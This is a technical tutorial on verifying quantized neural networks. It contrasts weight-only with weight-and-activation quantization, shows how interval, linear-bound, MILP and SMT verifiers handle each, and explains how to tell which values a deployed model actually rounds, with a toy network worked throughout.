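# Verifying quantized neural networks: parameter-only quantization and quantization of parameters and activations

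## What quantization changes and what a verifier proves

Quantizing a neural network means storing its numbers, or computing with them, in few bits, often eight and sometimes four, instead of the usual 32-bit floating point. A quantized network needs less memory and computing power, so quantization is common in phones, cars and other devices with limited hardware. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a car computer built to run 8-bit networks.

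Neural network verification tries to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in some set, including untested ones. Quantization changes the function that the network computes, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the quantized one. The extent to which existing verification methods still work depends on which numbers were rounded.

### Layers, parameters and activations

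A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b. Every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone: ReLU(v) = max(v, 0). A hidden layer, meaning one between the input and the output, therefore computes

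x′ = ReLU(Wx + b)

and the output layer computes Wx + b with no ReLU. Each entry of x′ is the output of one neuron.

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, which are set during training and stay fixed afterward. A neuron's activation is the value it outputs, which changes with the input. For example, on the inputs 1 and 1, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 computes 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. On the inputs 1 and 3, the same neuron computes 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0.

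A ReLU neuron is either on and passes its input along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Once you know which neurons are on, the whole network is a single linear function. Nearly every verifier uses this property.

### The quantization formula

Most quantization schemes use a straight-line relation between the stored integer and the real number it stands for. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the version that Google's TensorFlow Lite adopted. With q for the integer and r for the real number, the two directions are

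q = clip(round(r/s + z)) and r = s(q − z).

The constant s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring points on the grid. The constant z is the zero point, the integer that stands for the real number 0. Jacob and colleagues require 0 to be exactly representable because efficient implementations often pad the edges of arrays with zeros. The clip step limits the result to the range the integer type can hold, which is 0 to 255 for an unsigned 8-bit integer and −128 to 127 for a signed one. Many schemes set z = 0 for weights, which is called symmetric quantization.

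ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, defines the quantization step as *QuantizeLinear* and includes an example with scale 2, zero point 128 and unsigned 8-bit integers. The number 3 gives 3/2 + 128 = 129.5, which rounds to 130. Converting back gives 2 × (130 − 128) = 4. The error is half the scale, which is the largest error that rounding to the nearest grid point can cause. Clipping can cause larger errors. The number 1000 gives 500 + 128 = 628, which is above the 8-bit maximum, so it is stored as 255 and converts back to 254. The further a number lies outside the range, the larger the error.

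The value 129.5 is halfway between two integers. The ONNX standard rounds such ties to the nearest even integer, while other implementations round them up. Papers also differ on when to add the zero point z. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds it before rounding, as in the formula above, while *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) adds it afterwards. For a whole-number z, the two forms nearly always agree, but they differ when a tie is rounded to even and z is odd. For example, if r/s = 0.5 and z = 1, adding z first gives round(1.5) = 2, while adding it afterwards gives round(0.5) + 1 = 1.

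### Parameter-only quantization and activation-and-parameter quantization

*CodeGEMM* (2025), a paper on fast arithmetic for large language models, describes two common practices, quantizing only the weights and quantizing both the weights and the activations. Parameter-only quantization rounds the weights, and sometimes the biases, to a coarse grid and leaves the activations in real or floating-point arithmetic. Activation-and-parameter quantization also rounds the values that pass between layers. In *QEBVerif*, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) call the resulting networks partially and fully quantized, respectively.

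Papers use these names inconsistently. In the verification literature, "quantized neural network" usually means a fully quantized one. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define it as a network whose parameters, inputs and hidden-layer outputs are all integers. A theorem about "quantized networks" may well concern a different kind of network from a language model with 4-bit weights.

Parameter-only quantization mainly saves memory. In the variant that *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (2026) describes, the weights often take 4 bits or fewer and the activations stay in a format such as 16-bit floating point, which keeps low-precision errors from building up through the intermediate results. Quantizing the activations as well lets the chip multiply integers by integers, which saves time and energy, but activations are hard to fit on a grid of quantized values.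 According to *CodeGEMM*, a few extreme activations in language models are more than 2000 times as large as typical ones, so a grid wide enough to hold them leaves very little resolution for the rest.

For verification, the difference that counts is a simple one. Parameters are constants once the model is fixed, and activations depend on the input.

Weights and activations already differ when an engineer picks the scale. For weights, Jacob and colleagues essentially use the smallest and largest weight as the ends of the range. They can't do this for activations, so they record the ranges that occur during training and average them over thousands of steps. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) makes the same distinction for networks that are already trained. Weights can usually be quantized without calibration data (sample inputs used to choose the range), but activations often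 need a few batches of it. In *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, the engineer sets the activation range once, before deployment. Any later activation outside that range gets clipped, even if the market has changed, so whether clipping happens depends on future inputs.

Weights are rounded once, before verification starts, which leaves an ordinary network with slightly different constants. Activations are rounded every time the network runs, and the verifier represents each one only as a range of values. It therefore has to treat the rounding as part of the function, which turns the smooth slope of ReLU into a staircase.

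*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a verifier that represents a network as a graph of operations. Weight matrices and bias vectors are constant nodes, flagged as free of uncertainty, while input nodes are flagged as uncertain. Changing a weight's value replaces the contents of a constant node and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. A rounding step between two layers would be a new operation, and someone would have to work out new bounds for it.

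### The verification question

In words, the question is whether every input in a given region produces an allowed output. Henzinger and colleagues write it with a condition φ on the input and a condition ψ on the output. For a network f, the claim to prove is that

if φ(x) holds and y = f(x), then ψ(y) holds,

for every x. The same question can be turned around: is there an x that satisfies φ and whose output violates ψ? Such an x is a counterexample, and if none exists the property holds. The field's annual contest uses this second form. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain, each task consists of a network, a file that describes what a counterexample would look like, and a time limit.

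The standard property is local robustness. Take an image x\* to which a classifier gives the label l\*, and a radius r. The network is locally robust at x\* if it gives the label l\* to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x\* by at most r:

for every x, if ‖x − x\*‖∞ ≤ r, then F(x) = l\*.

Here F(x) is the label with the highest output score, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. Testing cannot settle this, even when the inputs are integers and the region is finite, because the region can hold too many inputs to check. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 coordinates, so if each can stay the same or change by one step in either direction, the region holds 3^784 images, roughly 10^374.

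A complete statement of the question must also specify the arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the same weights define different functions under exact real arithmetic, 32-bit floating point and k-bit integers, and that a property can hold for one of these functions and fail for another. Most verifiers use real arithmetic, on the assumption that the difference from floating point is negligible. That assumption has little basis when activations are quantized to 8 or 4 bits.

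A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so people also want completeness, or at least a high rate of useful answers. Soundness is still harder to do without, because anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a user has to trust the verifier when it reports a proof. The contest's scoring fits this view. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones. In practice, soundness is often qualified. LeCates and Wu say that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to floating-point rounding in the verifier's own calculations.

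A white-box verifier reasons about the network's weights and structure. SobolBox, a black-box entrant in the 2026 contest, instead samples inputs, searches near the promising ones for the largest and smallest outputs, and checks whether these violate the property. Any violation it finds is real, but its developer describes its answer that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound", because the range of outputs found by searching can be narrower than the true range. The bounds computed by a white-box verifier contain every output the network can produce, though they may be too wide to prove the property.

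### The example network

A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(0.6x)

h2 = ReLU(0.3x)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network's weights are 0.6, 0.3, 1 and −2, and its biases are all zero. The activations are h1 and h2. The property to prove is that |y| ≤ 0.1 for every x in [0, 1].

At x = 0.5 the activations are 0.3 and 0.15, and y = 0.3 − 2·0.15 = 0. Since x is never negative in the region, both neurons pass their values along, and y = 0.6x − 2·0.3x = 0 throughout. The property therefore holds with a margin in real arithmetic. The network is contrived. Its two halves cancel only because 0.6 is exactly twice 0.3, so any rounding that disturbs this balance changes y.

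The quantized versions of this network round each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Versions that also quantize activations round h1 and h2 the same way. In the formula, s = 0.25 and z = 0 for both weights and activations. Ties round up, so 0.125 becomes 0.25. The input x and the output y stay unrounded.

### How verifiers handle an ordinary ReLU network

Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. The verifier starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. In the example network, x in [0, 1] gives h1 in [0, 0.6] and h2 in [0, 0.3]. The lower bound on y is then 0 − 2·0.3 = −0.6, and the upper bound is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove |y| ≤ 0.1, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same x. The upper bound, for example, combines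 h1 = 0.6 with h2 = 0, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

Linear bounds avoid this problem by keeping a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. The method, known as CROWN or DeepPoly, encloses every ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes these backward through the network until only the input is left. If a neuron's pre-activation (the value v just before ReLU) cannot change sign over the region, ReLU is already a straight line there and needs no enclosure. LeCates and Wu call such neurons stable. In the example network both neurons are stable, so the verifier gets h1 = 0.6x and h2 = 0.3x exactly. Substituting these gives y = 0.6x − 0.6x = 0, which proves the property in one pass.

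Unstable neurons are where precision goes missing. If v ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph:

ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The lower line can be αv for any α between 0 and 1, and the variant called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest final result. With v in [−1, 1], the upper line is (v + 1)/2. At v = 0 it allows an output of 0.5, while the real output is 0, and such gaps accumulate over many neurons and layers. Debbas and colleagues use a related shape, the zonotope, which encloses the ReLU graph in a strip with two parallel edges. Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes all belong to abstract interpretation, in which the verifier replaces the exact set of reachable values with a simpler shape guaranteed to contain it, because the exact set is too complicated to compute.

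When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the input region into smaller boxes, or an unstable neuron into its on and off cases, and bounds each part separately. For a ReLU network, splitting on neurons must end because enough splits make every neuron stable. A verifier that then solves the remaining linear problems exactly is complete. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, combines this kind of search with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

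Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimizer. The solver accepts linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, so the verifier has to express ReLU in that form. The usual device is a switch b that is either 0 or 1, together with a large constant M. For h = max(v, 0) the constraints are

h ≥ v, h ≥ 0, h ≤ v + M(1 − b), h ≤ M·b.

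Setting b = 1 forces h = v, and b = 0 forces h = 0. The verifier adds constraints for the input region and the negation of the property, then checks whether any solution exists. If none exists, the property holds.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) explain why switches are enough in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The example network has four such patterns. With both neurons on, y = 0. Each of the other three patterns has a neuron off, which requires 0.6x ≤ 0 or 0.3x ≤ 0, hence x = 0 and again y = 0, so no pattern reaches |y| > 0.1. Larger networks are harder because there can be up to 2^n patterns for n neurons. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Solvers rely on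 ruling out large groups of patterns at once, and good bounds help because a provably stable neuron needs no switch.

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) starts from a logical formula. For the example network the formula would be

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and h1 = max(0.6x, 0) and h2 = max(0.3x, 0) and y = h1 − 2·h2 and (y > 0.1 or y < −0.1).

The solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any such values are a counterexample, and if none exist, the property is proved. The solver alternates between guessing the yes-or-no parts of the formula, here whether each neuron is on, and checking the arithmetic that follows from the guess. When a combination of guesses leads to a contradiction, the solver records the combination and never tries it again. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 contest, works this way and uses bounds on the network for the arithmetic check.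 SMT formulas can also be about fixed-length strings of bits instead of real numbers, and Henzinger and colleagues use that form to describe a quantized network's integer arithmetic exactly.

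## Finding out which numbers a deployed model quantizes

You can find out what a verifier has to model by following the input of one layer of the deployed model until it reaches the next layer. If any operation along the way rounds or clips a value to a low-bit grid, and that value depends on the model's input, the model quantizes activations, whatever its name suggests. The check should cover every kind of layer, because engineers often treat layers differently.

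The operations to trace are those that the inference engine (the program that runs the trained model) carries out on the target hardware. These can differ from the operations in the saved file.

### The two paths through a layer

In a parameter-only model, the engine turns each stored weight back into a real number just before multiplying. *Quantize ONNX Models*, from the documentation of ONNX Runtime, an engine for ONNX files, describes a tool that does this for 4-bit weights by replacing a matrix multiplication with two operations, DequantizeLinear and MatMul. DequantizeLinear acts only on the stored weights, so the layer's input reaches the multiplication unrounded.

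ONNX Runtime also has a single operation, MatMulNBits, that does both jobs for weights of 2 to 8 bits. According to Microsoft's *ContribOperators.md*, a reference for the engine's extra operations, MatMulNBits converts the weights with the usual formula. If the file contains no zero point, the engine uses 2^(bits − 1), which is 8 for 4-bit weights. With a scale of 0.25, a stored 11 means (11 − 8) × 0.25 = 0.75. Assuming a zero point of 0 would incorrectly give 2.75.

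Some formats, especially those below 4 bits, use a codebook instead of the formula. The stored integer is then a position in a table of values, as PyTorch's *Quantization Overview* (2026) explains. This changes little for the verifier, since each weight is still a constant.

When a model quantizes both parameters and activations, the engine multiplies integers by integers. Huang and colleagues break down a layer in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, into four steps. For one output neuron, with subscripts w, x and y for the weights, the input and the output, the engine

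1. adds up the products (q_w − z_w)(q_x − z_x) over all inputs, multiplies the sum by s_w·s_x/s_y, and adds the bias and z_y;
2. rounds the result to an integer;
3. clips it to the range of the integer type;
4. applies ReLU by taking the larger of the result and z_y.

The factor s_w·s_x/s_y converts the sum to the output's grid. PyTorch can merge the last two steps into one clip with a raised lower limit, so the model may have no separate ReLU.

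A single product can be as large as 255 × 127 = 32,385, so the engine needs a much wider register than 8 bits for the sum, typically 32 bits. On certain x86 chips, ONNX Runtime uses an instruction that adds another clip before that, reducing any result above the 16-bit maximum of 32,767 to that maximum.

The two paths give different outputs at the first hidden neuron of the example network. Both versions store its weight of 0.6 as the integer 2, which stands for 0.5. At x = 0.8, the parameter-only version computes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and passes that on. The version with quantized activations divides 0.4 by the scale 0.25 to get 1.6, then rounds this and passes on 2, which stands for 0.5.

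### What W4A16 and W8A8 mean

Engineers usually describe a format by the number of bits in its weights (W) and activations (A). W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. The 16 normally refers to ordinary 16-bit floating point, so W4A16 normally quantizes only the weights. vLLM is a popular engine for language models, and its guide *Choosing the right compression scheme* lists W4A16 as quantizing only weights and W8A8 as quantizing both.

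AMD's *Full List of Quantization Configuration Features* reverses the order in the preset names a8w8 and a16w8. A16 can also mean 16-bit integers, in which case the model does round its activations, although on a fine grid.

Names can also include a number type. W4AFP8 combines 4-bit weights with activations in FP8, or 8-bit floating point. vLLM's *FP8 W8A8* describes the FP8 variant E4M3 as having one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Its values are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2 and 0.25 apart between 2 and 4, so a verifier can't use one fixed rounding error for the whole range. NVFP4 and MXFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats for both weights and activations. Adding A16, as in NVFP4A16, means that only the weights are quantized.

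A name like "2-bit network" doesn't specify whether the weights, the activations, or both are quantized. *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021) quantizes only the weights. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) quantizes weights and activations separately in an image classifier, then attacks it with slightly altered images. Under a weak attack, 2-bit activations improved robustness by 33.47%, compared with 7.31% for 2-bit weights. Part of this gain could be an artifact, because rounding disrupts the gradients that such attacks follow, but the two kinds of 2-bit network still behave differently.

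### Static and dynamic activation scales

After finding a rounding step on an activation, you need to know where its scale comes from. In static quantization, calibration fixes the scale and zero point beforehand, and the tool writes them into the file as constants. In dynamic quantization, the engine computes them from the activations each time the model runs, which takes extra time but is usually more accurate. ONNX Runtime recommends dynamic quantization for transformers, the design behind most language models, and static quantization for convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

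For a signed 8-bit integer and a zero point of 0, ONNX Runtime's symmetric formula gives the scale

s = 2·max|h|/255,

where the maximum covers all the activations h that share the scale. Suppose one of them is 0.1 and the largest is 1. The scale is then about 0.0078, and 0.1 becomes the integer 13, which stands for roughly 0.102. If the largest is 50 instead, the scale is about 0.39 and 0.1 becomes 0. The rounding of one activation now depends on the others, so the verifier has to model the maximum and a division by a varying number as well as the rounding itself. Clipping, on the other hand, hardly matters, because the range stretches to fit each input.

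It also matters which activations share a scale. vLLM's *Compression Schemes* lists several choices, including one scale for a whole tensor (an array of numbers), one for each token (a word or part of a word), and one for each group of 128 values. If the engine packs several users' requests into one tensor and uses a single dynamic scale for it, one user's text can change how the engine rounds another's activations, so the output is no longer a function of a single input. A separate scale for each token avoids this.

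With the 4-bit floating-point formats NVFP4 and MXFP4, the engine rounds the scales too. NVFP4 combines a static scale for the whole tensor with dynamic scales for groups of 16 activations, and stores the group scales in FP8. MXFP4 uses groups of 32 and only allows scales that are powers of two.

Weights can also have many scales, often one for each output neuron, which is known as per-channel quantization. These scales are constants, so they don't make a model activation-quantized. They do affect how the engine adds up integers. With all zero points at 0, a scale that applies to all of a neuron's weights can move outside the sum:

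Σ (s_w q_w)(s_x q_x) = s_w s_x Σ q_w q_x.

MatMulNBits instead gives each block of 16 or more weights its own scale. An integer version then has to sum each block separately and rescale each sum before combining them.

### Cases where the label or the file misleads

A "weight-only" operation can still round its input. ONNX Runtime's MatMulNBits operation has a setting called accuracy_level. At 0, the engine leaves the input alone. At 4, Microsoft's reference allows the engine to convert the input to 8-bit integers internally but doesn't require it, so whether the input is rounded depends on the routine that runs on the particular processor. ONNX Runtime's code example for weight-only 4-bit quantization sets the level to 4.

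ONNX Runtime can replace a DequantizeLinear and MatMul pair with MatMulNBits before it runs the model, so a search of the saved file can miss MatMulNBits. The code change *Extend DQ→MatMulNBits fusion to support 2/8-bit weights and Cast(fp16→fp32) patterns* extended this replacement, previously limited to 4-bit weights, to 2-bit and 8-bit weights. Finding these operators requires inspecting the graph after ONNX Runtime has optimized it.

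Integer models can also look like floating-point ones. In the QDQ file format, ordinary operations alternate with pairs of QuantizeLinear and DequantizeLinear operations. Each pair returns a real number on the quantization grid. A QuantizeLinear applied to any value that depends on the model's input is therefore a sign of activation quantization, while a DequantizeLinear applied only to stored weights is not.

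PyTorch's dynamic quantization keeps activations in floating point between operations and converts them to 8 bits only for the multiplication. Someone who looked only at the values passed between layers would wrongly conclude that the activations weren't quantized. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer et al., 2025) uses this method on graph neural networks, which process nodes and their connections.

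The same model can have different numbers quantized on different hardware. vLLM runs FP8 models as W8A8 (8-bit weights and activations) on Nvidia's Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips, but as W8A16 (8-bit weights and 16-bit activations) on the older Ampere chips. A proof about the model on one chip may therefore not apply when it runs on another.

A configuration file needs checking against the software that reads it, because the software may ignore some settings. According to NVIDIA's *TorchAO Backend (Weight-Only PTQ)*, that backend ignores any activation settings. PyTorch's new quantization library, torchao, uses the same weight type, Float8Tensor, for weight-only and dynamic quantization. Its linear layer quantizes the input only if activation settings are attached to the weight. The configuration's name is more informative than the weight type. For example, Hugging Face lists Int4WeightOnlyConfig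 and Int8DynamicActivationInt8WeightConfig.

#### Quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training simulates rounding while the network learns, so that the weights adapt to it. The term describes how the weights were trained, not how the engine runs them. ONNX Runtime can run such a model directly as a quantized model if the exported file contains the QDQ pairs. If the model is deployed in floating point without the simulated rounding, the engine doesn't round any numbers to a low-bit grid.

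#### Quantized inputs

The model may also round its input. Huang and colleagues quantize the limits of the input region as well, because their networks do this. If the example network rounded x to multiples of 0.25, the region from 0.4 to 0.6 would reduce to a single stored input, 2, because dividing its limits by 0.25 gives 1.6 and 2.4, which both round to 2.

#### Layers left unquantized

Engineers often leave sensitive layers unquantized. ONNX Runtime's documentation suggests comparing the original model with the quantized one and exempting the tensors that differ most from quantization. One of vLLM's FP8 modes quantizes every linear layer except the last, which computes the next-token scores. Models can also mix formats, in which case vLLM's configuration file gives a separate format for each group of layers. The verifier therefore has to add rounding steps to some layers but not others.

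#### A quantized attention cache

When a language model processes a token, it computes two lists of activations, a key and a value, that later tokens use. The engine saves them in the KV cache, which can use a lot of memory with long texts. jianyuh (2026) points out in *Open Source Model Quantization Strategies* that this cache can be quantized independently of the weights. A W4A16 model with an FP8 cache therefore rounds activations despite the 16 in its name.

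A deployed model may round more than the cache. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* describes a configuration that also rounds the queries, which the model compares with the keys. According to NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache*, the attention routine on Blackwell chips works directly on FP8 queries, keys and values. The definition of the scale also varies. In AWS's *KV Cache Quantization*, the software multiplies by the scale to quantize and divides by it to convert back, so this scale is 1/s in the formula used here.

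### Formats in common use

Both kinds of quantization are common for language models. jianyuh lists W4A16 for the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models. vLLM recommends W4A16 for Ampere graphics chips, 8-bit floating-point weights and activations for Hopper, and NVFP4 or MXFP4 for Blackwell. Newer chips can multiply low-bit numbers directly, which gives engineers more reason to quantize activations. Language models with quantized activations usually use dynamic scales. PyTorch's overview omits instructions for static scales because its developers have seen few uses for them in torchao.

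Small vision networks on embedded devices more often use 8-bit integers for both weights and activations, with static scales. Huang and colleagues verify this kind of network, with signed weights and unsigned activations. Language models can also use integer activations. For example, vLLM supports 4-bit weights with 8-bit integer activations on Arm processors, the type found in most phones.

The table lists what a verifier must model for each format. It leaves out the much finer rounding of 16-bit and 32-bit floating point.

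| Format | What the engine rounds at run time | What the verifier must model |
|---|---|---|
| W4A16, W8A16, NVFP4A16, MXFP4A16 with floating-point activations | No activations | An ordinary layer with dequantized weights |
| MatMulNBits with accuracy_level 4 | Possibly the layer's input, to 8-bit integers | Dynamic scales for blocks of inputs, rounding and clipping, unless the routine keeps the input in floating point |
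| W8A8 integers, static scales | The layer's input and output | Integer sum, multiplication by a constant, rounding, clipping |
| W8A8 integers, dynamic scales | The layer's input | Maximum or range of the activations, division by a varying scale, rounding, clipping |
| W8A8 in FP8 | The layer's input, on chips that support it | Static or dynamic scale, rounding on an uneven grid, clipping |
| W4AFP8, W4AINT8 | The layer's input, to 8 bits | 4-bit weights as constants, activation scale, 8-bit rounding and clipping |
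| NVFP4, MXFP4 | The layer's input and its group scales | Maximum of each group, rounding of the scale, rounding to 4-bit floating point |
| Any of these with an FP8 cache | Also keys and values, and sometimes queries | Also rounding and clipping inside attention |

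## Verifying a parameter-only quantized network with an existing verifier

To verify a parameter-only quantized network, you replace each stored integer with the real number it represents and give the resulting network, rather than the original unquantized one, to an ordinary verifier. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, note that white-box methods for ordinary networks apply directly to networks quantized this way.

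### The procedure

1. Dequantize the parameters. For each stored integer q, compute s(q − z) with the scale and zero point that apply to it, or look the value up if the format uses a codebook. Do the same for the biases if the format quantizes them.
2. Export an ordinary network. Write the resulting numbers into the file as constants, so that only matrix multiplications, additions and ReLUs remain. A verifier that doesn't support DequantizeLinear can then still read the file.
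3. State the property as an input region and a condition on the output.
4. Run the verifier.
5. If it reports a counterexample, run the deployed model on that input.

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the weights and biases of a layer share one scale, which is the largest absolute value among them divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1, where Q is the number of bits. In one of their examples, a 4-bit output layer has weights −1, 0, 0.8 and −0.2, so the scale is 1/7. Dividing 0.8 by the scale gives 5.6, which rounds to 6 and represents about 0.857. Dividing −0.2 gives −1.4, which rounds to −1 and represents about −0.143. The verifier has to use these values, even though the second is more than a quarter smaller in magnitude than the original weight.

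For local robustness, it makes sense to run the quantized network on the central image x\* before starting the verifier. If the network gives x\* a different label, x\* is a counterexample and the verifier isn't needed. This can happen often with coarse quantization. For example, the smallest digit classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested was 92.83% accurate with 8-bit parameters and 81.09% accurate with 4-bit ones.

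The last step is needed because the deployed model computes in floating point. A counterexample that violates the property by a tiny amount in the verifier's arithmetic may not violate it on the device. Similarly, a property proved in the verifier's arithmetic may not hold on the device, which a later section covers.

### Why the proof applies to the quantized network

Write W̃ and b̃ for the dequantized weights and biases. A hidden layer of the deployed model computes

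x′ = ReLU(W̃x + b̃),

because the engine converts the stored integers with the same formula before it multiplies. Apart from floating-point rounding, the exported network and the deployed one are the same function, so whatever is true of one on every input in a region is true of the other.

Each layer is still affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) followed by ReLU, and the usual methods work with any constants in the affine part. In interval arithmetic, a weight w times an activation between l and u lies between wl and wu, with the bounds swapped if w is negative. DeepPoly uses W̃x + b̃ as both the lower and the upper bound, so the affine step adds no error. In MILP, the constraint h ≥ W̃x + b̃ is linear whatever numbers W̃ contains. Branch and bound applies one of these methods to each subproblem, so it also works with any constants.

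The verifier must recompute everything it derived from the original weights, including the range of each neuron, the list of stable neurons, the slopes of the linear bounds and the constant M in the MILP constraints. An M from the original network could be too small for the quantized one. The constraints would then exclude values that the quantized network produces, and the solver could wrongly report that the property holds.

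Low-bit weights don't make verification faster, since the verifier processes them as ordinary real numbers. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, ran DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes, on several quantized versions of a digit classifier. In one test, DeepZ took an average of 41.44 seconds per image with 16-bit floating-point weights and 40.99 seconds with 8-bit integer weights.

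### The example network after quantization

As shown earlier, the weight 0.6 becomes 0.5 on a grid with scale 0.25. Dividing 0.3 by the scale gives 1.2, which rounds to 1 and stands for 0.25. The output weights 1 and −2 are already on the grid. The exported network is

h1 = ReLU(0.5x), h2 = ReLU(0.25x), y = h1 − 2·h2.

Interval arithmetic gives h1 in [0, 0.5] and h2 in [0, 0.25], so it bounds y to [−0.5, 0.5], which is too wide to prove |y| ≤ 0.1. Both neurons are stable, so linear bounds give y = 0.5x − 2·0.25x = 0, and the property holds.

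Splitting the input range would also work. On a piece of width d, plain intervals give y between −0.5d and 0.5d, so five pieces of width 0.2 are enough for a proof. A real network with hundreds of inputs would need far too many pieces, so verifiers usually use linear bounds and split on neurons instead.

This network was lucky, because 0.6 and 0.3 both shrank by the same factor. Now change the second hidden weight to 0.4 and the output to

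y = h1 − 1.5·h2.

Before quantization, y = 0.6x − 1.5·0.4x = 0, so the property holds with the same margin as before. After quantization, 0.6 still becomes 0.5, but 0.4 becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2 and also stands for 0.5. The output is now

y = 0.5x − 1.5·0.5x = −0.25x,

and |y| exceeds 0.1 for every x above 0.4. A verifier that reads the quantized weights finds a counterexample such as x = 1. Replaying it gives h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0.5 and y = −0.25. A verifier that reads the original weights proves the property, and its proof is correct, but it's about a network that nobody deployed. Each weight moved by only 0.1, which is less than half the scale. The moves went in opposite directions, so their effects on y added up.

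Quantization can also make a violated property hold. With hidden weights 0.6 and 0.2 and the output y = h1 − 2·h2, the original network computes y = 0.2x, which exceeds the limit for x above 0.5. Rounding changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.25, so y = 0. A counterexample for the original network may therefore not be one for the quantized network. Transferring a result between the two networks requires a proven bound on the difference between their outputs, which a later section covers.

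### What ordinary verifiers can handle

Bound propagation is fast on small and medium-sized networks. In one test, Ugare and colleagues used a convolutional network with 8,960 neurons that classifies small colour photos. The property to verify was that no change to any 2 by 2 patch of pixels alters the label, which requires checking 961 patch positions per photo. DeepZ took about 150 seconds per photo on 24 processor cores, or 0.16 seconds per position. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors on quantized networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons and about 6 million parameters, whereas language models in the W4A16 format usually have billions of parameters.

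A fast run often ends without a proof, though. Ugare and colleagues only used networks trained for robustness, because DeepZ usually failed on other networks even before quantization. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. DeepPoly could prove few of the ten standard properties on the original networks, so they switched to retrained ones. After quantizing these to 8 bits, they proved 55 of the 450 combinations of network and property. Some of the others may be false, but the paper doesn't report how many.

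If bound propagation fails, the next option is a verifier that also splits cases, such as the contest winner α,β-CROWN. It works on a dequantized network without changes, but its search can take exponentially long.

### Reusing a proof across quantized versions

Engineers often compare several quantized versions of a network, and each version needs its own proof. Ugare and colleagues' tool, FANC, reuses part of the work between versions. It relies on templates, an idea from *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021), which used them to share work between different properties of a single network.

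A template is a box of values for the neurons in some hidden layer k. It is valid if the verifier can show that every point in the box leads to an allowed output. To check a new input region, the verifier first computes bounds up to layer k. If these fit inside a valid template, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

FANC makes its templates from the original network. It divides the image into patches, looks for the largest change to each patch that the verifier can still prove harmless, and records the box that this region reaches at layer k. For a quantized version it then takes the following steps:

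1. Run the quantized network on the central image and widen each template to include the values at layer k, plus a small margin.
2. Check each widened template on the remaining layers of the quantized network and discard the invalid ones.
3. Compute bounds for each input region up to layer k and look for a template that contains them.
4. If there is none, continue to the output as usual.

In the example network, the original activations at x = 0.5 are h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.15. Suppose the template is h1 in [0.27, 0.33] and h2 in [0.14, 0.16]. It is valid because every point in it gives y between −0.05 and 0.05. At the same input, the quantized network has h1 = 0.25 and h2 = 0.125, which is outside the template. Widening the template to include these values with a margin of 0.005 gives h1 in [0.245, 0.33] and h2 in [0.12, 0.16]. The widened template is still valid, with y between −0.075 and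 0.09, and it covers every input from 0.49 to 0.51. A margin of 0.02 would be too large, because the template would include h1 = 0.33 with h2 = 0.105, which gives y = 0.12.

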